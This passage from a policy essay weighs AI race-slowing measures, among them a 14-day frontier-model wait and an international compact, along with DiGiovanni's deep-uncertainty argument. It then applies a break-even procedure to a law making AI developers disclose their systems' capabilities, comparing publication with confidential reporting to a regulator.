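The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that the wait could grow longer. By the figures in Gan's model, a single 14-day delay across the whole industry would lower the risk by about one percentage point. A wait after every new model would lower it further. As of early December, however, Anthropic's rule applies only to Anthropic, and the joint proposal does not limit speed.

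A compact that limited speed would have to bind the racing developers, almost all of which are American or Chinese. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the support of both countries. American support looks doubtful. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reports that the White House intended to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Existing bodies could check a speed limit, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's institute. But countries that object to new oversight may well object to a speed limit too.

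Timing is another problem. Britain will host the leaders' summit in November 2027, and Burnham himself has said the world cannot wait that long to act. The whole race in Gan's scenario takes 18 months.

The compact could do harm by delaying something better. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. If the talks fail, Britain will have lost a year or more. The loss would probably be modest, because a British law could do little about a race between American and Chinese companies. The compact's second and third guardrails could also help prepare for a speed limit, because governments would need honest reports and independent inspectors to enforce one. The compact seems worth pursuing, as long as nobody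 treats it as a substitute for slowing the race.

### Does anyone know whether AI risk work helps?

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about how altruists should act under deep uncertainty, takes the worry about backfiring much further. He thinks work on AI risk could backfire in so many ways, including some that nobody has thought of, that we cannot say whether it does more good than harm overall.

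The argument relies on DiGiovanni's view that when someone has no idea whether a measure will backfire, any single probability they choose is arbitrary, whether it is 50% or some other number that feels right. DiGiovanni thinks it is more honest to describe such weak evidence with a range. If a measure does good at one end of the range and harm at the other, the evidence favours neither adopting it nor rejecting it.

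Suppose a hypothetical measure lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if it works and raises it by 10 points if it backfires. It breaks even on average when the chance of backfiring is one in six, about 17%. If the evidence supports only a range from 5% to 25%, the average effect could be anything from a 1.4-point reduction in risk to a 1-point increase. The midpoint of the range, 15%, gives a 0.2-point reduction, but DiGiovanni would question the basis for trusting the midpoint.

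DiGiovanni's view also undermines both sides of the dispute about the third best. Ng treats ignorance about direction as an equal chance of either direction, which DiGiovanni rejects. Lipsey partly agrees with DiGiovanni, since he says that policymakers cannot assign probabilities to the results of a large jump to the first-best rule. But Lipsey then recommends keeping the status quo. If the effects of acting are undetermined, so are the effects of not acting, and this uncertainty gives no reason to favor the status quo.

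Ng (2020), in *Effective Altruism Despite the Second-best Challenge*, considers a closely related problem for altruists, who cannot correct most of the world's faults. Their good deeds therefore have indirect effects through the faults that remain. By third-best reasoning, altruists should consider an indirect effect when they know its direction and otherwise act on the direct effect.

The usual reply to DiGiovanni is that weighing the possible effects roughly is better than not weighing them at all. People have to do something, and if they refuse to weigh the effects, they will act out of habit or self-interest. Someone whose guesses are only slightly better than chance will also do more good than harm over many decisions of similar importance.

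This reply is convincing only where guesses are better than chance. That is plausible for questions such as whether developers will cut their testing after a new rule, because people can check the answer and learn from their mistakes. It is much less plausible for the effects of AI policy on the distant future, where nobody gets feedback. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore hardest to answer for someone who cares equally about everything that will ever happen. A regulator with a narrower goal, such as preventing a catastrophe in the next ten years, has more evidence. Choosing that goal is a reasonable division of labour, but it does not refute DiGiovanni, because the later effects still exist.

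A better design can also settle some cases without a more precise estimate. Suppose the measure above comes with a safeguard that limits the harm from backfiring to 4 points instead of 10. The measure then breaks even at a 33% chance of backfiring, which is above the estimated range of 5% to 25%. Across that range, it lowers the risk by 0.5 to 1.7 points, so even someone who won't choose a number within it can support the measure.

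### A procedure, applied to disclosure

These ideas suggest a short procedure:

1. State the goal, and name the fault that the measure would correct.
2. Use the three-question test to check whether that fault was holding back another one. If nobody can tell, and the measure is clearly good in itself, go ahead, as Ng recommends.
3. If it might have been, work out how large the direct benefit has to be for the measure to break even.
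4. If the benefit could plausibly be smaller than that, change the design or add a second measure.
5. Start with the version that is easiest to reverse, and announce beforehand what evidence would end it.

A law could require AI developers to publish what their most capable systems can do, including those they have not released. Its goal would be to lower the risk of catastrophe, and the fault it would address is that outsiders cannot check for dangers they do not know about.

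Secrecy may also be restraining the race, so the test does not clear the law.

The model of racing teams by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates the third step. For two bitter rivals, making capabilities public raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 42%, before counting any benefit from outside scrutiny. Scrutiny would have to cut the 42% risk by about a fifth to bring it back to 33%. Nobody knows whether it would, so the table shows one case below that threshold and one above it.

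| | Scrutiny removes 10% of the risk | Scrutiny removes 30% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 33% | 33% |
| Publication | 38% | 29% |
| Confidential reports to a regulator | 30% | 23% |

The last row shows the result of the fourth step. If developers report to a regulator that keeps the details secret, outsiders can look for dangers without showing rivals how close they are. Secret reporting does better than the other two options in both columns, so the government can choose it without knowing how effective scrutiny will be. These figures depend on a regulator's experts finding as much as the public would, which may be too optimistic. Where a small lead matters less than it does in this model, publication does not speed up the race, and the additional scrutiny could make it the better choice.

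The regulator also has to keep the reports secret. If scrutiny removes 10% of the risk, confidential reporting is better than no disclosure as long as the chance of a leak is below about 44%.

Confidential reporting is also easier to reverse, because a government can publish the reports later if secrecy proves unnecessary but cannot take back what it has published. It could publish incidents and known dangers from the start, as the second guardrail of the Manchester Compact proposes, and withhold only the results that would show who is ahead. Before the law took effect, the government could commit to reviewing the confidential part after a year, and to ending it if the reports had leaked or if inspectors had found no danger that developers had not already disclosed.
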